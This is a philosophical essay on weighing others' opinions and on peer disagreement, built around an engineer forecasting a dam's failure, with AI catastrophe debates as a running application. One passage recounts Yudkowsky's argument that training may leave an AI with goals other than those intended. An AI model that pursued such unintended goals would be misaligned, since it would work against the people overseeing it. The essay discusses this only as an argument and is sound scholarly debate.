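Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, concedes that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that a dependent opinion is always worthless. Alves and Posselt retell his example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. A weather forecaster predicts a cold day, and several sensible people who know his record believe it only because he said so. They may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so their trust is a reason to trust him. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the point persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would know better than a layperson which colleagues to trust.

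A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the inspector is competent with probability 0.8. If he is competent, he is always right, and if he isn't, he calls every dam safe. He says this one will hold, which lowers the engineer's probability that it will fail from 50% to about 17%. A shopkeeper who knows nothing about dams but has dealt with the inspector for years then says she believes him. She would have trusted a competent inspector with probability 0.9 and an incompetent one with probability 0.3. If the dam is going to fail, the inspector must be incompetent, so the chance of her agreeing was 0.3. If the dam is sound, the chance was 0.78. Her agreement should therefore lower the engineer's probability of failure from 17% to about 7%.

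Goldman's algebra still holds, because the shopkeeper isn't a non-discriminating reflector. She never looked at the dam, but she is less likely to follow the inspector when he is wrong. Coady thinks Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, but on these figures they seem to disagree more about how many real followers are like the shopkeeper and how many are like the guru's. However many people vouch for the inspector, they can at most convince the engineer that he is competent, and competent inspectors make mistakes.

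Jennifer Lackey has a related objection, which Barnett discusses at length. She separates followers who use their own judgement from those who do not. The first kind check whether the source is reliable, watch for signs that it has gone wrong and compare what they hear with what they already know. In Alves and Posselt's version of the example, two laboratory analysts test a pizza after a diner with coeliac disease falls ill, and only one finds gluten. A third analyst, who was not there, sides with the one who found it because she knows and trusts her. Lackey holds that this third opinion still carries weight, because the analyst would have balked at a result that clashed with her own knowledge of food testing. Lackey agrees that a follower who merely parrots the source adds nothing, but she attributes this to the follower not thinking rationally.

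Barnett replies that a second opinion adds evidence only if an outsider could not have predicted it from the first. The third analyst's agreement is evidence if nobody knew beforehand whether she would find her colleague trustworthy. But if everyone already knew that she had checked her colleague's record and would accept whatever the colleague reported, her agreement about this pizza adds nothing. The earlier check was evidence, but it would have been just as strong if she had been absent. I think this reconciles most of the cases, and it gives the engineer a practical way to assess a letter that defers to somebody else, by asking whether the writer had a real chance of refusing to defer.

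Rumours are a useful test of the idea, because almost everyone who spreads one is a follower. Coady argues that people tend not to pass on rumours they find implausible, so a rumour that has travelled far has passed many small checks. Alexandra objects that people with shared false beliefs will find the wrong rumours plausible, as medieval anti-Semites did when they spread stories of ritual murder. But he accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so as they spread. The people who spread them care about the answer, several have some relevant information, and a colleague who repeats nonsense gets a reputation for it. The townspeople also care whether the dam will fail, but their agreement is likely to be less informative than a workplace rumour, because few of them know anything about the dam and nobody will remember in twenty years who wrote a foolish letter.

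### When dependence helps

None of this means that more independence is always better. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, examines a supposed proof by Finnur Dellsén that experts' agreement is a better guide to the truth when the experts are more independent. Dependent experts agree more often than independent ones, but Wright points out that Dellsén's proof assumes both groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. All the extra agreement must then come when the hypothesis is false, which makes the dependent group's agreement weaker evidence. If we assume instead that both groups are equally likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is false, the dependent group's agreement is the better guide.

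The reversal could happen when one engineer knows the geology, another knows the concrete, and they can rule out failure only by talking to each other. Once they do, their opinions are highly correlated, but their agreement is better evidence than two separate guesses would have been. Wright also notes that ten experts with identical skills who decide separately are rather like one person checking the same evidence ten times. He thinks a group's trustworthiness comes from a range of critical viewpoints that its members actually use.

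Barnett's arithmetic also shows that agreement is stronger evidence when people are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose two people who are each right five times in six agree. If one always copies the other, we should be 83% confident that they are right. If they are independent, we should be 96% confident. If their strengths are so different that they never make the same mistake, we should be certain. The survey formula gives the right answer in the first two cases but about 98% in the third, which is another sign that it is only a rough guide. If a geologist, a concrete specialist and an insurer all expect the dam to hold, an engineer should give that more weight than the same prediction from three geologists in one department.

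### Information cascades

A crowd can amount to very few independent opinions even when every member is careful and honest. Coady thinks the economists' model of information cascades captures what is true in Goldman's argument. In a simple version, people take turns saying whether the dam will hold. Each has one private clue, which is right two times in three, and has heard the earlier speakers' conclusions but not their clues. Before anyone speaks, the odds are even.

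The first person says what her clue suggests. The second does the same, because if his clue conflicts with hers, the two cancel out and he is free to go with his own. Suppose both say that the dam will hold. Their clues favour a sound dam by 4 to 1. If the third person's clue suggests failure, it only reduces the odds to 2 to 1, so she says that the dam will hold whatever her clue is. The fourth person realises that he can learn nothing from her answer, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. Three hundred people can all say that the dam will hold, each reasoning correctly, without the last 298 revealing their clues.

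If the first two disagree, the process starts again with the next two. The crowd eventually settles on "it will hold" one time in five when the dam is going to fail, and four times in five when it is sound. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/4, and an onlooker who put the chance of failure at 50% should lower it to 20%. That is a real update, but it is no larger after three hundred speakers than after two. If the three hundred had each reported their own clue, their reports would have settled the matter almost beyond doubt.

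In a cascade, nobody hides anything or misreads anyone, and each speaker would do worse by ignoring the others. This differs from the smoke-filled room, where people kept silent and mistook their neighbours' outward calm for real calm.

Timing also matters in this model because the early speakers supply nearly all the information, so the engineer should want to know who wrote first and what they knew. Since the crowd's agreement rests on only two clues, modest public news can break it. Suppose a new seepage reading is three times as likely if the dam is failing as if it is sound. The odds in favour of a sound dam fall from 4:1 to 4:3, and the next person with a worrying clue will say that the dam is going to fail. Until a new cascade forms, people's statements again depend on what they privately know, so an optimistic letter from someone who has just seen the reading is stronger evidence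 than one from the week before.

### How people come to be worried

The same tests apply to the pessimists. If the engineer discounts the town because its people copy each other, she should ask how her own colleagues came to agree with her. Barnett suggests asking how likely each person convinced by someone else's argument was to accept it if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. An assistant who admires the engineer might have accepted a good argument with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.8, so his agreement is almost no evidence that the argument is good. A hostile reviewer might have accepted a good argument with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.03. The reviewer is much harder to persuade, but her agreement would be stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely if the argument is good as if it is bad.

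Who joins the worried group is a separate problem. Suppose a thousand engineers read a summary of the report. If the dam is sound, 3% of them find it alarming, and if the dam is going to fail, 6% do. The alarmed engineers form a committee. Every member is worried whether or not the dam is sound, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1. The committee's size is evidence, because it has about 30 members if the dam is sound and 60 if it is going to fail, but a visitor can use it only if he knows how many people read the summary and were not alarmed.

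The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this problem about AI in a sceptical essay of 2023. People who find the arguments for catastrophe convincing are more likely to join the community that works on them, so a newcomer meets many convinced people. Sempere pointed out that the arguments are filtered too, because an able group had spent a long time producing arguments for danger and no comparable group had put the same effort into looking for arguments against it. Someone who reads everything on the subject may then find that most of the good arguments are for danger, even if a similar search would have turned up equally good arguments against it.

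Pessimists reply that people grow more worried the longer they study the question, and that if the arguments were bad, many of those who joined would by now have seen through them and left. This is a fair test in principle, but people who leave are hard to count. Someone who stops believing that a dam is going to fail will probably take up something else, and has little reason to write an essay about changing their mind. Those who stay are then worried regardless of how the evidence has changed. The same pattern would appear among people who work on pandemics or nuclear war, whether or not their worries are well founded. It would be better to follow everyone who began studying the question in a given year, including those who later dropped it, and compare their opinions at the start and the end.

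Optimists are also subject to selection, so correcting for it on only one side would replace one bias with another. People who believe a type of dam is dangerous tend not to build it, so a survey of builders will find confidence for much the same reason that a survey of the committee finds alarm. Firms that sell dams pay for research into why the dams are safe. People who think a warning is silly at first sight seldom read the rest, so most of the optimists anyone meets will not have studied the case.

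### Optimists who have read the report

If uninformed calm is weak evidence against the forecast, the optimists to look for are those who have studied the arguments for it and remain unconvinced. There may not be many. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, an AI alignment researcher relays Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own vocabulary, which sceptical outsiders rarely learn, so the outsiders object to the belief in general terms without addressing the detailed arguments. A lack of detailed rebuttals is therefore weak evidence that the arguments are good, because outsiders would neglect them even if they were bad.

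The researcher had learned the vocabulary, put the chance of doom at around 5%, and answered Yudkowsky's arguments one by one. One of these is an analogy with evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who care about ice cream instead. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training an AI system towards one goal may leave it with another. The researcher replies that evolution could shape only how people learn and what they find rewarding, whereas the training of an AI system works directly on its values and thinking. Whether or not this reply succeeds, a reader can examine it, which nobody can do with a letter that just says the dam is fine. (A reader who does accept the reply should then be careful not to count it again as one more person's opinion.)

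How much such people's opinions should change a forecaster's estimate depends on whether a good case would have changed their minds. Suppose five engineers who began as optimists agree to read the full report. Each would become pessimistic with probability 0.4 if the dam is going to fail and with probability 0.1 if it is sound. The likelihood ratio for failure is then 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, for an engineer who stays optimistic and 0.4/0.1, or 4, for one who becomes pessimistic.

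| Readers who come round | Likelihood ratio | P(H), starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.79 | 44% |
| 2 of 5 | 4.7 | 83% |

On these figures, unconverted readers are informative, and five of them could be stronger evidence than the hundred correlated experts. But the last row shows that this helps the pessimist as often as the optimist. In that row, three of the five still think the dam will hold, yet their colleague who is making a forecast should now be very worried.

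The figures assume independent readers who are open to persuasion. If the five discussed the report over lunch, they may count as only one or two independent readers. If they had publicly mocked it beforehand, they might have stayed optimistic with probability 0.95 about a failing dam and 0.98 about a sound one. All five staying optimistic would then lower the engineer's probability that the dam is failing only from 50% to about 46%. People who volunteer to read a report in order to rebut it are probably closer to this case, and people who volunteer because it already frightened them have the opposite bias. The engineer would learn most if somebody else, such as a court or a professional body, picked the readers without asking what they thought and reported how many changed their minds in each direction.

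She should also ask them for numbers, because "optimist" covers a wide range. A researcher who puts the chance of doom at 5% disagrees sharply with someone who puts it at 95%, but is hardly saying that things will be fine.

### Recognising a bad situation

Someone who lets optimists move her can still recognise a bad situation while she is in one, contrary to the fear that ended the case for no weight, if she counts the chorus once and gives it limited weight. Suppose she treats the hundred correlated experts as a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 1/1.3 and lowers her probability that the dam will fail from 50% to 43%. A month later she finds soil in the seepage water, which is 20 times as likely if the dam is going to fail. Her probability should now be about 94%. It would be 95% if she had ignored the experts, so listening to them has made little difference to her estimate.

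After thirty letters and the same discovery, the engineer who multiplied her odds by 0.8 for each optimistic letter is at only about 2%. She counted one fact, that the town is calm, thirty times. Her error grows with each new letter, so no single later discovery is sure to correct it. With a correlation of 0.2, by contrast, the rough formula gives a ratio of only about 1/1.4 even for a million experts who were 85% optimistic, so one moderately worrying measurement would outweigh them all.

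The fear is better founded for someone who treats correlated experts as independent. Hearing the 85 optimists would have lowered her probability to 0.2%, and the soil in the water would raise it only to about 4%. Her single update contains the same error as the thirty letters, even though it looks careful. Anyone using the opinions of a large group needs to judge how much its members depend on each other, and should probably err on the side of assuming too much dependence when a disaster is at stake.

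A pessimist may answer that some disasters come without a warning sign such as soil in the water, so everything looks normal and the optimists stay confident until the end. But if nothing she could observe, including other people's opinions, differs between a failing dam and a sound one, then ignoring optimists will not help her recognise the failing one either. She will put the chance of failure at 50% whichever dam she lives below. To tell them apart, she needs an observation that depends on the state of the dam, and the considered opinions of people who have inspected it are one of the few she can get without drilling.

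## The reply from disagreement among equals

Suppose one of the people who wrote to the engineer has inspected the dam himself. He has read the same seepage records, has as much training as she does and has been right about other dams as often as she has, but he puts the probability of failure at 10%. According to the Bayesian reply, she should estimate how likely he was to give that figure for a failing dam and for a sound one. Philosophers who study disagreement usually start instead from the fact that she has no more reason to trust herself than to trust him.

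According to conciliationism, she should move substantially towards a peer's opinion when she learns that he disagrees, whereas on a steadfast view she may sometimes keep her own. Both sides accept that she should listen to his arguments and that his competence matters. They disagree about whether she may use her own reasoning about the dam in deciding how far to trust his.

### The restaurant bill

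The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. One does the sum in her head and becomes confident that each share is $43. Another does the same and gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree. When they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or drunk tonight. Christensen thinks the first diner should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

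The drop in confidence can be large. Suppose each diner gets the sum right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Before they compare answers, the first diner should be 99% sure of $43. Afterwards she knows that at least one of them is wrong. Their records are equally good, so the mistake is as likely to be hers as her friend's, and her credence in $43 should fall to just under 50%.

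Christensen reaches a similar conclusion about forecasts, which depend more on judgement. If two meteorologists with equal records study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

One might answer that two people can read the same evidence differently and both be reasonable, so neither has to change their mind. Christensen tests this with two doctors who have examined the same patient. One is 65% confident in the simpler of two diagnoses, and the other is 65% confident in the one that fits the data slightly better. If the first doctor is right, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for her to order that treatment while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's view equally well.

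The philosopher Thomas Kelly allows more latitude. If one person's credence is 0.7 and another's is slightly lower, he thinks both may be reasonable and neither has to change. He seems right about small gaps, since hardly anyone could defend 50% over 48% for a dam. But the gap between 50% and 10% is much harder to explain as a harmless difference in judgement.

### Why disagreement does not raise one's own standing

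Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gave the best-known argument for conciliationism, defending the equal weight view. On this view, when you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given to being right in a disagreement of that kind, setting aside your own reasoning on the disputed question. Elga counts someone as your peer if that probability is 50%.

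He imagines two friends who watch a long series of horse races and separately judge who won each one, without ever learning the official results. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy of them, and she could be more than 99.9% confident that she had been right more often than her friend. She would have excellent evidence that she was the better judge just from comparing her answers with his. Her friend could do the same calculation and conclude that he was the better judge.

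Elga finds this absurd, and he seems right. Philosophers call this sort of reasoning bootstrapping. It is no better even if the first friend has judged the races more accurately, because she can't tell that from a list of disagreements.

A pessimist who calls optimists unreliable because they are optimistic is reasoning in a circle. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam will fail and her colleague thinks it will hold. She concludes that he is a poor judge of dams and that his opinion need not affect hers. But her only ground for this is her belief that the dam will fail, which is what he disputes. By the same reasoning, she could dismiss five hundred people who disagreed with her and conclude that she is a better judge than all of them. Optimists can make the same mistake by calling her an alarmist because of her forecast, then ignoring the forecast because an alarmist made it.

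Her colleague's answer gives her some evidence that he has made a mistake, but just as much evidence that she has. Christensen compares this to two watches of the same make, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Each reading is a reason to trust the other watch less, whichever one you are wearing.

Judging people by what they believe is not always circular. We can discount a man who is sure he is the messiah, or a mother who is sure her son is the best violinist in his school, because we know about delusions and about parents in general. We don't need to compare the violinists. Similarly, the engineer could discount optimism among people who live below dams if she knew that such people had stayed calm below other dams regardless of the dams' condition. This is the invariance claim again, but here it rests on evidence from other dams, not on her view of this one.

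### Kelly's two steadfast views

In 2005 Kelly defended what Elga calls the right-reasons view. On this view, if two people have the same evidence and only one has judged it correctly, that person may keep her opinion and the other should change his. She may keep her opinion because the evidence supports it, not because it is hers.

Kelly later moved some way towards the conciliationists in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture while alone in her study. The proof is sound and she understands it, so she is rightly almost certain. She then shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. Kelly thinks it would now be unreasonable for her to stay almost certain. Even the first colleague's verdict must lower her confidence somewhat. Otherwise she would be just as confident when she heard the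 second verdict and could ignore that too, and so on through the whole profession.

Kelly calls his new position the total evidence view. It holds that what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people have concluded from it. He objects that the equal weight view seems to ignore the original evidence. Suppose two peers have credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in a claim, and their shared evidence supports 0.2. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5. Kelly agrees that the person at 0.2 should move up, but by less than the person who misread the evidence should move down. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but one peer has misjudged it at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. Splitting the difference puts both at 0.8. Kelly doubts that a high credence could become reasonable just because two people who both misjudged the evidence have told each other their conclusions.

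Christensen replies in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that conciliationism is a rule for responding to one piece of evidence, the fact that a peer disagrees. The pair at 0.8 responded properly to each other but are at fault for misreading the rest of the evidence. The person who moved from 0.2 to 0.5 is not at fault, because she judged the original evidence correctly and then gave proper weight to a peer's opinion that happened to be misleading.

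He also thinks that the person at 0.2 and a bystander should treat the two opinions differently. The bystander knows the original evidence and learns of one opinion that fits it and one that doesn't, so he should end somewhere below 0.5. But she can't use her own opinion to check itself, so her only check is her peer's opinion, which disagrees with hers.

The engineer may find Kelly's view hard to apply. It implies that she may stay closer to her own figure if the seepage records support 50%, and that her colleague may stay closer to his if they support 10%. But each thinks they have read the records correctly, so each will conclude that they may stay closer to their own figure. Kelly's answer is that people who reason well have at least some ability to recognize that they have done so. Peers who have shared their reasons can also examine how each of them reached a conclusion, as one might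 open up two thermometers that disagree. The engineer therefore has good reason to go through the records with her colleague line by line. Kelly's answer helps her less if they have already done that and each still thinks the other has misread them.

When a forecaster has examined her critics' reasons and found them weak, but a capable critic has gone through the same reasons and still finds them strong, the forecaster has some evidence that she misjudged them. In arguments about AI, people sometimes go further than Kelly and say that once she has found the reasons weak, her critics' disagreement adds nothing. That would be true if she never misjudged a reason.

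Conciliationism also gives its own supporters a reason to be less confident in it. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject. Christensen told the website 3:16 AM that he is less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, though he suspects he is still a little more confident than it allows.

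### The Independence principle and the absurd answer

Christensen's position rests on the Independence principle. When you use someone's opinion about a claim to decide whether to change your own, you should judge how far to trust it without relying on the reasoning that led you to yours. This rules out saying "the dam will fail, he says it won't, so he is wrong and I can ignore him."

Its hard case is a diner who says each person's share is $450, more than the whole bill. Nobody thinks the friend who got $43 should now be undecided between the two answers. Yet the natural reason for ignoring $450 is that it can't be right, and this looks like the forbidden kind of reasoning.

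Christensen answers that the diner who got $43 did more than mental arithmetic. She also checked that a share can't exceed the total, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic. The diner who got $450 evidently did not. So she can dismiss $450 because of how reliable her method was, without appealing to the answer it gave.

Elga discusses a similar case, in which one diner gets $28 and her friend gets $280. Before doing any arithmetic, the first diner might have thought they were equally likely to be right if they disagreed. But she would also have thought that if she found her friend's answer insane, her friend had probably made the mistake. She does now find it insane, so she may favour her own answer. This works because she doesn't know what her friend thinks of $28. If her friend finds $28 just as insane, and each has been wrong about half the time in past cases like this, Elga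 thinks they are back to even odds.

In Kelly's view, the diner can see that the bill is less than $450, and this evidence far outweighs a friend's opinion. Bogardus (2009), in *A vindication of the equal-weight view*, defends giving peers equal weight but finds both Christensen's and Elga's explanations of such cases inadequate.

Strong confidence alone does not settle the matter. In another of Christensen's examples, someone adds up three numbers on a friend's lottery ticket, which has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and finds that the total doesn't match the winning number. The friend does the same sum and announces that she has won. Suppose each of them makes a mistake in one sum in a hundred, and a mistake is equally likely to produce any of the million totals. If the friend is wrong, her mistake happened to produce the winning number, and that coincidence is about as unlikely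 as holding the winning ticket. If she isn't joking, the probability that she has won is therefore about 50%, although a moment earlier it was reasonable to be 99.9999% sure that she had lost.

Critics of the Independence principle raise a harder version of the restaurant case. The diner works out $43 on paper, checks it, and repeats the sum several ways on a reliable calculator. Her friend appears to do the same and gets $45. Most people think the diner should stay nearly certain of her answer. Christensen agrees, but argues that this doesn't break the principle. Two people who had both been so careful would almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened, perhaps that one of them is joking, lying or only pretending to calculate. The diner can rule out most of these explanations for herself but not for her friend. She could have reasoned this way before she saw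 the bill, so she isn't relying on the answer being $43.

A disaster forecaster can seldom use this defence, because it works only when the method is so reliable that ordinary mistakes are less likely than jokes or lies. An engineer predicting a dam's behaviour over the next twenty years and a colleague who disagrees with her could each be wrong about the clay, the rainfall or the age of a drain. She knows that she isn't joking, but this hardly helps when an ordinary mistake is far more likely. Calling optimism absurd also gains her little if the optimists find her forecast just as absurd.

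### When the dispute runs through many questions

Elga thinks people can hold the equal weight view without suspending judgement on most of politics and philosophy, because the view doesn't require them to give equal weight to everyone who seems as clever and well informed as they are. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on this question, though Beth may be as intelligent and careful as she is.

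This looks uncomfortably like a larger version of the pessimist's circle. One could object that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as a single dispute and set aside her views on all of it. Elga replies that this would leave her too little to judge Beth by. Someone can set aside what the tabloids say about a film star and still have a definite opinion of her, but not if they also set aside the belief that the Earth exists. Ann's views about souls, rights and suffering are so central to her outlook that without them she has no settled opinion about Beth's moral judgement. She knows that Beth is good at mathematics, but her view on whether mathematical ability goes with good moral judgement also depends on her ethics. So the equal weight view does not determine how Ann should respond to the wider dispute.

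Elga limits this defence to disagreements that run very deep. If Ann and Beth shared most of their political outlook and differed only over abortion and a few related questions, Ann would have enough common ground to judge Beth, and might have to give Beth's view a good deal of weight.

The engineer and her colleague agree about how water moves through clay and accept the same records, and their past judgments about other dams show how reliable each of them is. So she can't dismiss his opinion by claiming that their dispute is too deep to be settled neutrally.

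The dispute over whether AI will cause a catastrophe is closer to Ann and Beth's. Pessimists tend to think a system more powerful than people, with goals of its own, is dangerous until someone shows otherwise. Optimists tend to think engineers will make AI safe by testing and correcting it, as they have with other technologies. Each side therefore puts the burden of proof on the other. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find a similar pattern in the earlier question of whether AI will transform society at all. They argue the two camps differ mainly over assumptions that technical knowledge can't settle, such as whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and described himself as "mildly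 depressed".

But the two sides still accept the same mathematics and can read the same experiments, and many of them have made forecasts about AI that have since come true or failed. Each side can use these to judge the other. I would call the AI dispute tangled in parts, so pessimists and optimists should give each other's overall probabilities less weight than the two dam engineers should, but they should still listen to each other on narrower questions where they have common ground.

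A pessimist should also avoid counting linked disagreements as separate marks against a critic. Suppose an optimist disagrees with her about how fast AI will improve, whether anyone will notice dangerous behaviour and whether developers will be able to correct it. If all three answers follow from his belief that progress will be gradual, she has found only one disagreement. And if there is no neutral verdict on which of them is the better judge, that is no reason for her to think she is.

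### Ten people and three ways to combine them

"Equal weight" is easy to understand when two diners each have one answer, but less clear when the members of a group assign different probabilities. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) examines several obvious ways to state the view in Bayesian terms and finds them untenable.

Suppose ten equally qualified engineers study a dam. One puts the probability of failure at 80% and the other nine say 5%. The simplest rule is to average the probabilities:

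(80% + 9 × 5%) / 10 = 12.5%

A second rule is to average the logarithms of the odds and convert the result back to a probability. The odds are 4 for the pessimist and 1/19 for each of the others. This is the same as multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root, which gives odds of about 0.081, or a probability of 7.5%.

A third rule treats each opinion as a separate piece of evidence. Kenny Easwaran and three co-authors examined a rule of this kind in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016). For two people with credences p and q, it gives

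pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

which amounts to multiplying their odds. For the ten engineers, the combined odds are 4 × (1/19)^9, so the probability of failure is about 1 in 80 billion.

That seems ridiculous here, but the rule, unlike averaging, allows agreement between peers to raise their confidence above where either began. Christensen considers someone who is 92% confident of a claim and then learns that a peer is 91% confident. Averaging would lower her credence slightly, but learning that a peer reached nearly the same conclusion should surely make her more confident. Multiplying the odds raises her credence to about 99%. Easwaran and his co-authors call this effect synergy.

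The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose someone finds soil in the seepage water, a finding that is again 20 times as likely if the dam is going to fail as if it isn't. The engineers could combine their opinions and then update, or each could update before they combine them.

| Rule | Before the discovery | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 12.5% | 74% | 56% |
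| Average the log-odds | 7.5% | 62% | 62% |
| Multiply the odds | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 4 billion | 99% |

It shouldn't matter whether the engineers hear the news before or after their meeting, but it does under two of the three rules. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) raises a problem of this kind for Elga's framework. The third rule fails worst because it counts the soil evidence ten times when all ten engineers update on it before combining their opinions.

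The third rule, multiplying the odds, also assumes that each engineer began at 50% and then moved because of separate evidence. Suppose instead that they all began at 5%, because about one dam in twenty of this type fails. Then only the pessimist has found evidence that changed the estimate, and the combined probability should be 80%. The same ten numbers can therefore mean almost certain safety or probable disaster, so the pessimist should ask the nine whether they started at 5% or reached it through evidence.

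Each averaging rule has a weakness. If nine people said 0% and the tenth said 80%, averaging the probabilities would give 8%, however good the nine people's reasons were. Averaging the log-odds would give 0% if even one of the ten said 0%, so one overconfident person could determine the result. When ten people have mostly the same evidence but read it differently, I would use one of the averages, preferably the log-odds if nobody claims to be certain. When each person has separate evidence, multiplying the odds is more accurate, provided one adjusts for any shared starting point and for correlated opinions.

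Both averages imply that the lone pessimist should lower her forecast from 80% to around 10%. On Kelly's view she might stay higher if the records really supported 80%, though he too would give a lot of weight to the opinions of nine independent colleagues.

### Aumann's theorem

Some people take a stronger view than the conciliationists, and hold that rational people can't knowingly go on disagreeing at all. They usually cite a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976 in a short paper called *Agreeing to Disagree*. It has three main conditions:

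- Two people start with the same prior probabilities.
- Each updates by Bayes' rule on what he or she privately learns.
- Their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge. This means that each knows both figures, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that too, and so on without end.

If all three hold, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have never told each other their evidence. (The theorem also assumes that they both know what kinds of thing each of them might have learned.)

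To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between them. Given C, the first person's probability for H must be p whatever she privately learned, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Averaging over everything she might have learned therefore gives P(H|C) = p. By the same reasoning, P(H|C) = q, where q is the second person's probability. They started with the same prior, so P(H|C) is the same for both, and p equals q.

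John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis added in 1982 that two such people will come to agree if they keep announcing their latest probabilities and updating on what they hear, as long as they could have learned only finitely many things.

People can agree in this way without having found the truth, or even used all their evidence. Suppose a dam will fail only if exactly one of its two gates has jammed, and each gate independently has a 50% chance of having jammed. One inspector checks the left gate and the other checks the right. Whatever they find, each puts the probability of failure at 50%. They could go on agreeing indefinitely, but if they told each other what they had seen, they would know for certain whether the dam was going to fail.

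Lasting disagreement shows that at least one condition fails. The two people may have started with different priors, one of them may have updated badly, or one may doubt that the other is honest or rational. We can't use the theorem to determine which of these happened or who is at fault, and no real pair of people meets the conditions exactly. Attributing the disagreement to different priors doesn't end the argument either. Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that people who hold different priors should also disagree about where those priors came from. If the engineer thinks she is pessimistic only because her first job was on a dam that burst, she has reason to trust her prior less.

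So the theorem doesn't prove that the engineer's critics are irrational or that she should adopt their view.

### Modesty and deference

Yudkowsky attacked a broader form of conciliation in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He calls it modest epistemology, a general policy of distrusting one's own judgement when it conflicts with that of experts or of most people. The usual argument for the policy is that cranks also feel sure they are right. His best-known counterexample is the Bank of Japan. He had sided with economists who thought the bank's monetary policy was far too tight, although he had no relevant credentials. The bank later loosened its policy, and he believes the results showed the critics had been right.

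Yudkowsky makes a fair case against automatic deference. Cranks' confidence doesn't show that nobody can tell good reasoning from bad, just as dreamers' belief that they are awake doesn't show that nobody can know they are awake. But the equal weight view never required automatic deference. Yudkowsky argued that the people who ran the bank had little to gain personally from getting the policy right. A conciliationist could accept this as a reason to discount their judgement, because it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's own view of interest rates. One success that he picked himself is also weak evidence of how often outsiders are right when they overrule experts.

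In a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel asked the reverse question of how far other people should defer to Yudkowsky. He thought many were deferring too much, and argued mainly from Yudkowsky's record. Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky had expected that nanotechnology might soon wipe out humanity, and thought his own small group had a substantial chance of building extremely capable AI within about a decade. Garfinkel also counted against Yudkowsky some of what he said in the 2008 debate with Hanson.

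Several people replied that Garfinkel had chosen mostly failed predictions. Yudkowsky had made some of the predictions when he was about twenty, and he had taken the risk from advanced AI seriously years before most researchers did. Others thought readers should evaluate his arguments, not his reliability.

This argument is better than the pessimist's circle, because both sides appealed to evidence that someone could check without first deciding whether AI will kill everyone. They disagreed about which predictions to include. A fairer test would be to collect every forecast that Yudkowsky and his main critics made over some period, and only then check how they turned out. Evaluating the arguments directly is good advice for people who can do it. Those who can't will have to trust somebody, and Yudkowsky's case for immodesty is hardly a reason to defer to him.

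### Fair grounds for discounting a critic

Under the Independence principle, the engineer can give some of her critics very little weight, as long as her reasons for doing so don't depend on her being right about the dam.

- Field. A writer who has never studied dams deserves less weight than one who has. This is harder to apply when people dispute which field is relevant. Fisher and Severini, for example, want a wider idea of expertise in debates about the future of AI.
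- Record. She can look at how a critic's past forecasts about other dams turned out. She should include the false alarms he correctly dismissed as well as the failures he missed.
- Interest. She can discount the dam's owner on this ground, but should apply the same test to anyone who would gain from a warning, herself included.
- Acquaintance with the argument. She can ask a critic to explain why she expects the dam to fail. If he can't, he is probably rejecting something he hasn't understood. But she must not make agreement the test of understanding, or she will be back in the circle.

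She will find it hard to apply these fairly once she knows what each person concluded. She could ask an assistant to remove the conclusions from the letters and give her only each writer's account of her argument, with a summary of his training, record and interests. She would then decide how much weight each writer deserves before learning which of them are optimists. If she rated a writer highly and then learns that he thinks the dam will hold, she should not lower his rating.

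## Reactions that were expected in advance

Suppose the engineer has rated her critics fairly, and several of those she rated highly think the dam will hold. She may still see no need to change her forecast, because she knew before she published that they would say so. That can be a good reason not to change it now, but only if she had already adjusted it to account for their view.

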